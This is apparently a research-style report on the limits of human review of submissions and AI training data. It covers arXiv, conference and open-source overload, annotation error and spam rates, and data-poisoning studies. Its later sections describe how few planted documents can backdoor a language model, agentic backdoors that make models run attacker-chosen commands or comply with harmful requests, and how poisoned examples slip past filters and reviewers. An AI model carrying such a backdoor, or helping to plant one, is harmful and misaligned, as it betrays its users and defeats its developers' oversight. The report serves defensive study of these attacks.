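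SocArXiv reports a much higher rejection rate than before but doesn't have figures for total submissions. It now accepts only social science papers and has suspended submissions of technical AI research. Its managers hope that some of the growth in accepted papers comes from genuine research by people. The counts aren't enough to confirm this, because they would also rise if moderators were missing more AI-generated papers.

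### Conferences with too few reviewers

arXiv's 2025 rule relies on peer reviewers at journals and conferences, who are mostly unpaid and overloaded too. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Governance Outruns Analysis*, studied the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Submissions rose from 11,672 to 19,814 in a single year, or by 70%. The number of reviews rose by 62%, from 46,748 to 75,859, so the average fell from 4.005 reviews per paper to 3.829.

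The drop is surprisingly small, and about 3,500 more reviews would have prevented it. But writing 29,000 extra reviews in a year takes more people or more work from each. The average doesn't show whether the additional reviewers were less experienced or whether everyone spent less time on each paper. Xing and Brian also point to evidence that AI writes some reviews, and a generated review counts as much in the average as a careful one.

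For its 2027 conference, ICLR decided to recruit reviewers more systematically from among its authors. Each paper needs a registered author who has published at one of 24 listed venues and will write at least three reviews. Anyone with three or more papers has to write six. Teams without such an author are exempt but can submit only one paper, while the limit for other authors is 20.

Xing and Brian applied these rules to the previous year's submissions. The rules would have required 84% as many reviews as were actually written, and 81% of authors would have owed none. An author with three papers would have had to write six reviews, the same as an author with 20. The rule for newcomers would have affected few teams, since only 8.7% of papers had no qualified author. But it gives those teams a strong reason to add a published researcher's name, because one such co-author raises their allowance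 from one paper to as many as 20. Authors didn't yet face these rules, so their actual behaviour may differ.

### Open-source software

Maintainers of open-source projects receive outsiders' proposed changes as *pull requests*. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) compare the maintainers' current situation to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone overwhelms a website with requests. They collected complaints from blogs, Reddit and a mailing list for mentors. They then looked for the same problems in about 1.2 million pull requests and 820,000 issues (bug reports and requests) from 294 popular repositories, covering 2023 to 2025.

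A statistical model extended the weekly pattern of 2023 and 2024 through 2025 to estimate what would have happened without the surge in AI use. The table shows how pull requests in 2025 differed from that estimate. A one-time contributor is someone who sent a repository exactly one pull request or issue.

| Contributors | Number of pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.8% higher | 1.1% lower |
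| Recurring | 6.9% higher | 3.5% lower |
| One-time | 5.8% higher | 18.2% lower |

The last figure is a relative change, equivalent to a drop of about 9 percentage points. This implies that maintainers merged roughly 41% of one-time contributors' pull requests instead of an expected 50%.

These results support only part of the complaint. Pull requests from one-time contributors did get worse, or maintainers became more suspicious of them, but there was no large increase in their number in these projects in 2025. The 294 repositories received about 520 more pull requests a week than the model predicted, but only 25 of those came from one-time contributors and the rest came from people who had contributed more than once. The estimates are also rough. The merged share fell less overall than in either group, which is hard to explain when the mix of contributors barely changed.

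Afroz and colleagues didn't observe who used AI, and other changes in 2025 could have contributed. When they treated the surge as if it had begun in January 2024, the model showed no false effect for pull requests but did show one for issues, so the results on issues are less reliable. The sample also leaves out small projects, where one maintainer may do all the reviewing.

Maintainers have explained why even a modest increase in submissions can be hard to bear. Some say that rejecting a generated pull request takes longer than writing the code themselves. A beginner's mistakes used to show a mentor what the beginner had misunderstood, and a beginner who got help could become a colleague. Generated code hides those mistakes, and some mentors feel they are now checking a machine's work for free. Several groups within the Python community took a year off from mentoring because of burnout.

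Many projects responded by making it harder to contribute. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their six-year programme of paying for security reports in January 2026, after the share of valid reports fell to about 5%. Other projects accept code only from people they invite, or close unsolicited pull requests. One organisation on the mentors' mailing list blocked contributors for the first time in its ten years.

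Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers about possible remedies and then asked 229 people in open source how likely they were to adopt each one. The most popular were stricter automated tests (73%) and closing pull requests unread if they have obvious warning signs (71%). Two thirds would make contributors show that they understand their own code. Only 39% favoured verified identities or endorsements, the approach arXiv chose, and 34% favoured recruiting more people to sort submissions. The survey measured intentions and didn't test whether the remedies work.

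The popular measures are easy to adopt, but they may deter beginners who would later have become maintainers. Afroz and colleagues warn that a project can look healthy for years before the shortage of maintainers becomes apparent. If they are right, projects that use these measures to save reviewers' time will eventually have fewer reviewers.

### A company that doubled its output

The results from a company with paid developers look more encouraging. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share that were *reverts*, which undo earlier changes,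 fell slightly.

Human review suffered as the firm's pull requests grew 3.1-fold and its pool of reviewers only 1.5-fold, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total also grew, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without commenting.

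Human review hasn't declined like this everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 open-source repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI use, and this share held steady from early 2024. The rate for pull requests with such traces was typically 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. The review rate did fall, from about 50% to below 30%, among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many coding agents at once.

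Several differences could explain why the firm coped better than many volunteer projects. Its contributors were employees who knew the code and would have to deal with the consequences of their mistakes, whereas a stranger may want a merged pull request mainly for a CV. The firm could also add reviewers and pay for automated review. The data from He and colleagues also run four months longer, into a period with better coding models.

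The two studies also measured different outcomes. Afroz and colleagues counted contributions that maintainers rejected, while He and colleagues counted changes that the firm accepted and later reverted. Open-source maintainers could be rejecting more bad code while reverts in their projects stay flat, as they did at the firm. The firm's merge rate also fell, from 91% to 85%, a larger drop than Afroz and colleagues estimated for open-source projects overall.

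### What reverts don't measure

A faulty change leads to a revert only if someone notices the fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty, developers notice half of the faults, and they revert half of those. Reverts then make up 1% of changes. If 8% of changes are faulty but developers notice only a quarter of the faults, reverts still make up 1%. This could happen if people read less of the code, as they did at this firm.

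He and colleagues also checked whether AI-written changes led to repairs. In the two weeks after such a change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the firm's code than to open a new feature. They call this link coarse because they couldn't see whether the fix touched the same files. They conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but they can't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

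Reverts are an especially poor measure of deliberate sabotage. A careless bug often breaks something that users notice, but someone who plants a security weakness will try to keep the program working normally. If reviewers miss the weakness, it may never be reverted.

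## How good is the review of data made for training?

Companies that pay for training data can choose, test and dismiss their contributors, which arXiv and open-source maintainers mostly can't. They also decide how much work to commission. Human review should therefore work better for them than on an open website. The few published error rates for checked data range from under 2% to 26%, and one cheaper project did considerably worse.

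### How a project checks its annotators

Most projects begin by screening people. For *QA-Align* (2021), a dataset in which workers matched statements of the same fact in two sentences, the researchers first posted a "trap" task to find people who could do the work. Those people read detailed guidelines, completed a follow-up survey and went through three practice rounds with feedback. The researchers then kept six of the best. Six people can't produce hundreds of thousands of labels, so larger projects rely on rules that a manager can apply to thousands of strangers.

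Zhang and colleagues' set of chatbot comparisons, Community Alignment, is an unusually well-documented example. A data-labelling company recruited 3,603 annotators and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. In two rounds during 2025, they chose their favourite of four chatbot answers and continued the conversation for two to four turns.

Every annotator started with ten training conversations. Of the training tasks, 9.4% were attention tests, in which only one of the four answers had anything to do with the prompt. For example, the prompt might ask for a school science essay, and the other three answers would be about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. The project removed anyone who failed two or more tests. It grouped annotators into "queues" of 500 people from one country and language, and a queue couldn't start the real work until it had passed at least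 85% of its tests.

These rules are looser than they may sound. If each test replaced one of the ten conversations, the average annotator saw only one test, and most could not have failed twice. If the 9.4% refers to turns, annotators saw about two to four tests each. Someone who picks answers at random passes a quarter of tests on average, so the rule would catch 56% of such people with two tests and 95% with four. A queue could also reach 85% with a fifth of its members picking at random if everyone else passed every test.

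Annotators also had to explain each choice in writing. During training, auditors inside the project and managers at the labelling company rated the explanations in a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations as high, medium or low quality. A queue needed 85% of its rated explanations to be medium or high. Ten conversations for each of 3,603 people is about 36,000, so the sample covered around 3% if it was not much larger than 1,000.

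In the main phase, the project asked for explanations on 28% of annotations and continued the audits. It removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, reused the same text or seemed to be writing with AI. Over the whole project, it removed more than 350 annotators, about a tenth as many as are in the final dataset.

The auditors rated only the explanations, though, not the choices. The instructions told annotators to follow their own opinion, so there was no correct choice to compare with. An annotator who picked an answer at random and then wrote a sensible reason for it would pass. Annotators in all five countries had to write their explanations in English so that the labelling company could audit them, so a thoughtful person who wrote poor English might fail. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the data may not represent people who speak no English.

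Attention tests are also much easier than the work they are meant to check. For Meta's report on an earlier family of models, *Llama 2* (2023), annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers 1.4 million times, in 14 weekly batches. As the chatbot improved, they more often marked the two answers as almost equally good. Meta trained a program to predict their choices. It was right for 79% of the pairs in which annotators had called one answer significantly better, but for only about 55% of the pairs they had found nearly equal, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Weaknesses in the program probably explain some of its errors on close pairs. But annotators' choices on those pairs may also depend largely on mood or taste, and a manager can learn very little about how well someone makes them from a test with one essay and three irrelevant answers.

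Gold items with harder questions would be a better test, as long as the mix of good and bad items suits the purpose. Another option is to add a second reader. In *QA-Align*, an item cost 30 cents when one worker labelled it, and 82 cents when two workers labelled it independently and a third settled any disagreements. For a million items, the difference would be $520,000.

The researchers spent the extra money on the data for developing and testing models, and left the training data with one worker per item. This is a reasonable use of a small budget, since a wrong answer in a test distorts every score, while a model can still learn from training data that contains some wrong examples. High volume also makes it harder to have a second worker check training data. Meta's weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, so a second opinion on everything in the last batch would have required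 about 250,000 more judgements.

### Errors that remain after checking

The lowest error rate comes from a project that paid for second readers. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) describes 9,045 questions for testing language models, each with a list as its answer, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a choreography award in a certain period. One of 44 annotators wrote each question and answer from a Wikipedia table, and a different annotator checked them. The second annotators approved 39% without comment and flagged 51% for minor corrections, and the project discarded the remaining 10%. At least one more reviewer verified every correction.

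Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran then audited 481 questions drawn from all eight subject areas and both types of question. They compared each reference answer with its source table and found errors in eight, or 1.7% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 3.2%). That interval implies roughly 70 to 290 faulty questions in the full set. Most of the eight had ambiguous wording rather than a wrong fact. Mistakes in the Wikipedia tables wouldn't count as errors in this audit.

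In a project that used specialists, far more errors remained after review. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha et al., 2025) proposes DataRubrics, a set of criteria for judging papers that present new datasets. Experts applied it to 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and recorded details such as whether people or models had labelled the data. A second expert reviewed and corrected each paper's annotations. The researchers later rechecked 100 data points with help from the output of a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, and found that 26% still didn't match what the dataset paper reported. Often the expert had recorded annotations by people as the work of a model.

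If those 100 were a random sample, the true rate was probably between 18% and 35%. But Winata and colleagues don't explain how they picked them. If they concentrated on cases where the model disagreed with the experts, 26% is too high for the annotations as a whole. It may be too low if they overlooked mistakes that the model also made, which is a real possibility because GPT-4.1 mini often confused human and machine labels too.

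A hotel booking company got worse results from crowd workers, despite sensible precautions. In *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), 124 people compared short AI-written hotel advertisements with the full descriptions and marked any wrong or unsupported passage. The researchers ran three pilot studies and admitted only native English speakers with approval rates above 90% on earlier jobs. They offered £8 an hour, plus an hourly bonus of £4.60 for anyone who passed two attention checks. One check was an advertisement that described a Dubai hotel as having views across the Hudson River to New Jersey.

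Only 24% of the workers passed the checks. Experts at the company then examined 60 of the marked passages, 20 for each of three types of error, and found nothing wrong in 32. Because they examined only marked passages, they could identify false alarms but not mistakes the workers had missed. The sample contained equal numbers of each type of error, so it doesn't reflect how often each type occurred. Schmidtová and colleagues also don't report limiting the sample to workers who had passed the checks, so passages marked by those who passed may have been more reliable.

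The differences seem to depend largely on how easily a person could look up the answer. The *ListQA* checkers had a table that contained it, the experts had to find a detail somewhere in a research paper, and the crowd workers had to search a long description. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that the crowd workers marked a fact as unsupported when they couldn't find it quickly, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function. False alarms were more common for the longer descriptions, which fits that explanation. Patent examiners face a similar problem with prior art, except that an examiner who finds none has to accept the application, while these workers rejected facts they couldn't find.

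These three studies all concern evaluation, the kind of work for which the *QA-Align* researchers paid second readers. None of them measured data that a developer had bought for training. Training labels for equally difficult tasks may well contain more errors if they usually come from one person.

### How common are careless and dishonest annotators?

Bad annotations come both from people who are trying to do the job and from people who aren't. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) used two datasets that kept answers from people who had been classed as spammers by the original researchers. In the first, 123 people rated the same 350 items for harmful language, and 19 of them (15%) were classed this way. In the second, 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answered 16 questions about their experience of such work,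 and 40 (19%) were classed as spammers.

The original researchers combined several quality checks to identify spammers, so the term here includes people who were merely inattentive. The two rates may not be typical. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only these two suitable, mostly because the researchers behind the others had never published the spammers' answers or had since lost them.

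A spam rate of 15% among raters matters much more when only one person labels each item. If 123 people rate every item, 19 spammers can shift the average a little. With one label per item, about 15% of the labels come from someone who wasn't trying. That share could be higher if the project pays by the item, because people who don't read the material can label more items.

In the hotel study, 76% of workers failed the attention checks, which would suggest a much higher rate. But for an earlier set of hotel advertisements in the same article, each worker faced one check, containing a very prominent mistake. Of the 30 workers per advertisement, 19 to 22 remained after the researchers removed those who failed, so about 27–37% failed. The failure rate evidently depends on how hard the checks are and how many a worker has to pass. A worker who misses the Hudson River check may also be tired or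 confused rather than dishonest.

### Removing spammers also removes dissenters

Without attention checks, a project can still look for suspicious patterns in the answers. Projects commonly score annotators by how well they agree with others and remove the lowest scorers. This makes sense if every item has one right answer, but it can badly misjudge annotators when people sincerely disagree.

Suppose that 80% of honest annotators would call any given comment harmless and 20% would call it harmful, and that their answers are independent. Two honest annotators agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of comments. A spammer who reads nothing and always answers "harmless" agrees with an honest annotator on 80%, and so looks more reliable than the honest ones. Someone who sincerely finds 60% of the comments harmful agrees with the others on only

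$$0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 44\%$$

A filter based on simple agreement would remove this person first and the spammer last.

Fleisig and colleagues found much the same with real annotators. They tested three established methods: Cohen's kappa; CrowdTruth, which weights agreement by how ambiguous each item is; and MACE, a statistical model that estimates how often each annotator answers without trying. All three were poor at finding the known spammers. On the Mechanical Turk data, no method classified people more accurately than treating everybody as honest, which is right 81% of the time. On the harmful-language data, kappa and MACE did slightly better than treating everybody as honest, but only when they removed a small share of annotators. CrowdTruth in particular reduced the variety of opinion in the remaining data.

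The methods failed partly because most spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's. The few who stood out tended to repeat one answer, but many spam filters are designed to catch random clicking. In simulations, the filters caught random clickers much more easily than people who always gave the most common answer.

Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators based on their answers alone. Above that limit, every method moved the average rating further from the honest annotators' average. Since 15–19% of the annotators were spammers, even a filter that removed only spammers would leave at least two thirds of them in the data if it stayed within the limit. Projects therefore need other evidence, such as attention tests or the time people spend on each item.

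If chatbot developers want to know which answers people find offensive, the minority who take offence are part of the result. A developer who filters out these annotators will train a model on something closer to unanimous approval, and may never notice because the remaining annotators will agree with each other more.

### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

A large commercial project can attract spam faster than its managers can deal with it. In 2025, the business magazine Inc. reported on internal documents from Scale AI, which supplies labelled data to AI developers. The documents concerned "Bulba Experts", a programme to train Google's AI that Scale was supposed to staff with specialists. According to Futurism's account of the report, contributors flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The spam included gibberish, false information and reasoning generated by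 ChatGPT-like tools.

Scale AI disputed the story and told Inc. that it had safeguards to find and remove spam before anything went to customers. If those safeguards worked, the spam took up reviewers' time but did little harm to Google's models. A flood of bad submissions shows that recruitment and screening failed. Judging the review itself requires knowing how much spam remained in the data Google received, which a random audit of that data could establish.

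Other Scale documents show that contractors can be removed by mistake. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, which summarises a Business Insider investigation, the company had left spreadsheets about thousands of contractors open to anyone with the link. The spreadsheets labelled people "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and one file was titled "Good and Bad Folks". Some documents also named contractors whom the company had "mistakenly banned". A wrongly banned annotator loses income, and the project loses a good reviewer. Outsiders often have no records from which to calculate how frequently this happens.

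### Annotators who use AI

An annotator who asks a chatbot for the answer isn't supplying the human judgement that the developer paid for. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33–46% of crowd workers had used a language model for a text summarising task on Mechanical Turk. The estimate covers only one platform and a task that chatbots do especially well.

A newer study found a much lower rate. Researchers examined about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies and judged that fewer than 1% contained text that a person probably hadn't written, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* On Mechanical Turk, about 16% of 400 responses did. Andrew Gordon, the lead author, thinks even those came mainly from old-fashioned scripted bots rather than chatbots, because the answers were poor and inconsistent. Chatbots that the researchers ran on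 the same survey outperformed people on nearly all measures.

Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, paid for the study, employs two of its authors and built the detection tool. In a trial, the tool flagged all 125 surveys that chatbots had completed and didn't wrongly flag any of 124 people. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had earlier shown that chatbots could complete such surveys unnoticed, objected that nobody outside the company can verify this, because Prolific hasn't released the tool. Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of survey data and wasn't involved, called the work rigorous.

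The two results don't show that AI use has fallen sharply since 2023, because the earlier estimate counted people who got help with their writing, while the later study mainly looked for surveys that a machine had completed. The later study's participants also had high approval ratings and were answering questions about themselves, which takes little effort. Rating long chatbot answers or writing an expert solution is harder, so people doing that work are probably more tempted to use AI.

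Developers evidently still find contractors using AI to produce training data. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for doing so. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), the agencies manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit them for AI use. The dismissals show that the agencies sometimes catch people using AI, but a handful of cases in a workforce of that size can't show how many use it.

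Attention tests may even increase the share of annotators who secretly use chatbots. In the hotel study, two language models, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, passed an attention check, while three quarters of the workers failed the checks they faced. Suppose 10 of 100 annotators secretly use a chatbot and all pass, while 24% of the other 90 pass. Chatbot users would then make up almost a third of those who remain. Real tests are usually easier for people than these were, so they would raise the share by less.

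Agencies have turned to rules and monitoring instead. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the internal rules forbid ChatGPT, the writing aid Grammarly and AI detectors, so a contractor who fears a false accusation presumably can't check their own text with a detector. Scale AI's platform for freelancers, Outlier, uses identity checks and screen monitoring, which can also help stop people from working through someone else's account. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about these practices in four European countries in October 2026. Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. By early November, regulators hadn't found any wrongdoing. If the complaints succeed,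 labelling companies may have to rely more on judging the work itself, which is becoming harder as chatbots improve.

### What developers don't publish

To judge the review, a developer's customers would need the error rate of the labels that passed it, which developers rarely disclose. Zhang and colleagues are more open than most, but they report only that queues had to reach 85%, not what each queue scored. The summaries that the EU requires contain even less about quality. OpenAI's summary omits how many of the vendors' examples a second person read, how many contributors the vendors dismissed and how many of those dismissals were mistakes.

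Labelling companies may worry that publishing an error rate would make them look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing. Cost is a weaker reason not to publish one, at least for ordinary mistakes. If about one label in ten is wrong, rechecking 900 randomly chosen labels gives a precise enough estimate of the error rate. At five minutes each, that takes 75 hours, or about two weeks' work for one person.

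## How many harmful examples must get through, and can readers spot them?

Rechecking 900 random labels can show roughly how common ordinary mistakes are, but it would almost certainly miss a few hundred harmful examples planted among millions of good ones. Planted examples are also more dangerous than the same number of ordinary mistakes because they all teach the model the same thing.

Suppose 1,000 training examples answer the same kind of question and 100 of the answers are wrong. If the wrong answers have nothing in common, a model will mostly learn the right one, because 900 examples support it. Now suppose 250 documents contain an odd phrase that occurs nowhere else, always followed by the same kind of text. The model learns to write normally from millions of other documents, but none of them shows what should follow that phrase, so its only evidence on that point comes from the 250.

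Researchers call such a phrase a *trigger* and the hidden behaviour a *backdoor*. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input, so ordinary tests may never reveal it.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, attacks would become less practical as models grew, because larger models learn from more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents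 in random places. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the models' text, or how unpredictable it was, with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents had no such effect. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest models therefore saw more than 20 times as much clean text, but the extra text gave them no noticeable protection.

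Two further experiments gave similar results. In the first, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen. In the second, they planted examples during fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that makes a raw model into an assistant. This backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the success rate.

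Gibberish is a mild form of harm, though, and 13 billion parameters is small for a current model. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive realistic fine-tuning. In the Pythia experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The most important limit for reviewers is that the planted documents contained long runs of random text, which any reader would have noticed. The experiment shows how few documents can be enough once they are in the training set, but not that they could pass review.

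### More serious behaviour, and when the share matters

In a later experiment, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an AI agent run a program of the attacker's choosing on the user's machine. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer.

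When planted text made up 0.1% of the first training stage, the backdoor survived the clean training that followed. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts, and the smallest did so for 13.1%. With the other trigger, the largest model did so for 10.5%. The rate for a single attempt may be much lower, since an average of about 8% per attempt could produce the 92.7% result.

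The dose was also much larger than in the gibberish experiment. At 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, it was 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The attack still worked occasionally at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to Souly and colleagues' total. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so their results don't show whether this behaviour depends on the number of planted documents or their share of the training data. The planted documents that worked best read like routine technical writing, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests.

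The number needed also varies with the model and the behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B learned to answer "Michael" in German from 500 planted examples among 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. Adding enough clean data weakened the behaviour in runs with 500 planted examples, but in runs with 1,500 it reached a peak rate of 42–62% however many clean examples the researchers added, up to 400,000.

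For some kinds of harm, the share of harmful examples does matter. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a general fondness for a person, country or religion. A mixture of 2,000 planted and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one of 4,000 planted and 6,000 clean, which has the same 40% share. The share probably mattered because this attitude had no trigger, so the clean examples competed with it directly.

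### What this demands of review

If an attack needs $k$ planted examples to survive, and review catches a share $r$ of them, the attacker has to submit

$$n = \frac{k}{1-r}$$

For $k = 250$ harmful examples to get through, an attacker must submit about 2,500 if reviewers catch 90% of them, and about 25,000 if they catch 99%. Writing that many would once have been a serious obstacle, but a language model can now write 25,000 documents at little cost.

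Recall can't exceed the share of items that somebody reads. If reviewers read a random 1% of contributions and recognise every planted one they see, recall is 1%, and the attacker needs to plant about 253 examples to get 250 through. To reach 90% recall, reviewers would have to read at least 90% of contributions, which is feasible for a set of ratings but not for a web crawl.

Review is a stronger defence against attacks that depend on the share of planted examples in the accepted data, rather than their number. Suppose an attack needs that share to be 40%. If review catches 90% of the planted examples and rejects nothing else, they would have to make up 87% of all submissions.

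The formula also treats each planted example separately, which is too pessimistic if one discovery leads to others. A site that rejected 2,250 of 2,500 similar documents would probably notice the attack. Reviewers who read only 1% of items still have a 92% chance of reading at least one of 253 planted documents. If they recognise it, they can search for the same phrase or check the contributor's other submissions. But if they recognise only one in ten of the planted documents they read, the chance of finding at least one falls to 22%. Reading a small sample can therefore be worthwhile if planted examples look suspicious to reviewers.

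### Can filters recognise planted examples?

Most of the evidence on spotting harmful examples concerns programs rather than people. Programs don't get tired and can compare thousands of examples at once, so their failures are some evidence that people would fail too. However, a person might notice things that a program misses.

The planted examples in *Phantom Transfer* were short answers to everyday questions. For instance, the answer to a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit was "59°", which is correct. A model with a hidden bias had written the answers, and the researchers had removed any that visibly referred to the target of that bias. Models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the bias.

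Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences. Some searched for unusual word frequencies, and others used a language model to judge the examples. In one case, the researchers first told the judge how the attack worked and what its target was. None of the four main filters flagged more than 6% of the planted examples, and they flagged a similar share of clean data, so they could barely tell the two apart. The same kinds of filter had caught every planted example in several cruder attacks. After the judge that had been told about the attack filtered the data, GPT-4.1 still named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 56% of answers, compared with 50% after a random tenth of the data was removed.

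Having another model rewrite every answer helped more than the researchers' summary suggests. It cut how often GPT-4.1 mini named Ronald Reagan from 78% to 24%. But the effect was inconsistent, and the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

The main experiments favoured the attacker, who had supplied the entire dataset. The harm was also mild and sometimes easy to find afterwards. When the researchers directly questioned models biased towards Reagan, a judge noticed something odd every time, compared with 30% of the time for a clean model. Questioning worked much less well when the bias appeared only after a trigger. Draganov and colleagues thought the examples looked harmless, but they didn't formally test human readers. Such readers would probably find nothing to object to in a correct temperature conversion. If the harm lies in a faint pattern across thousands of answers, reading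 them one at a time is unlikely to reveal it.

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested a more realistic mixture of 100 planted examples and 5,040 ordinary ones, most of which came from a collection of mathematics problems. The planted examples were meant to make the finished model reveal questions that other people had contributed. The study tested three detection programs, each applied in three ways, and a language model acting as judge. Five of these ten set-ups caught nothing. The best one caught 39% of the planted examples, and 37% of the items it flagged were planted. The judge caught 4%, and 1.7% of the items it flagged were planted, which is no better than picking items at random.

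Even the best filter would probably not have stopped the attack, since it missed about 61 planted examples. In a separate test, 50 were enough to raise the share of training questions that one model repeated almost word for word from 2.4% to 8.8%. Still, the filter cut the number of items to review from 5,140 to about 105, more than a third of them planted. Someone who read those together might see a pattern that wasn't apparent from any single item.

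Filters do much better when nobody has tried to hide the planted text. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues planted undisguised, garbled strings of words that would let the owner of a dataset prove that someone had trained a model on it. A standard quality classifier rated all of these texts as low quality, and the researchers concluded that a simple perplexity check would also expose them. They didn't report how much ordinary text the classifier would reject, so the result gives its recall but not its precision.

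Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe!*, applied the same kind of filter to openly harmful examples and to disguised ones that looked harmless. They mixed 100 harmful examples with 1,900 ordinary ones and removed the items with the lowest quality scores. Removing the bottom 10% left 30 of the 100 openly harmful examples, and removing the bottom 30% left 6. Most of the disguised examples survived the same cuts, but they did little damage in the mixture. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama 2's answers scored 2.35 and 2.51 after training on mixtures with two sets of disguised examples, compared with 2.25 after training on ordinary data alone.

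The serious problem was a third kind of example, which the researchers had rewritten to score well on quality while remaining harmful. When the filter kept only the best-scoring 10% of the data, 91 of these 100 examples passed and made up nearly half of the filtered data. Llama 2's harmfulness score was then 3.30, compared with 1.65 for ordinary data under the same filter. A strict quality filter can therefore make an attack stronger if the attacker knows roughly what scores well.

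### Tests with human readers

A few researchers have directly tested whether people can spot harmful examples, but the studies are small and don't closely resemble real review. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025), which covers 65 papers, notes that collecting human judgements takes considerable work. Researchers who study poisoning often just assume that if a change is hard to notice, a person would still give the example the same label.

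The test in *SteganoBackdoor* (2025) comes closest to ordinary reading. Six doctoral students in machine learning looked through 100 short texts, one of which was a planted sentence that had passed all the automatic filters in the study. They had read the paper and had unlimited time, but didn't know whether any of the texts were planted. Two of the six found the sentence. The researchers rightly draw no conclusion from such a small pilot, since the result is compatible with a true detection rate from about 4% to 78%. If readers caught a third of planted examples, an attacker who needed 250 to get through would have to submit 375.

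Other studies told people that one item in a small group was planted and asked them to find it. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), 34 students chose among five texts. When the trigger was a whole topic, they did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. They more easily found sentences that didn't fit the surrounding text, although polishing made some of these harder to spot. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people looking for planted images also did no better than chance, even after learning what triggers typically look like.

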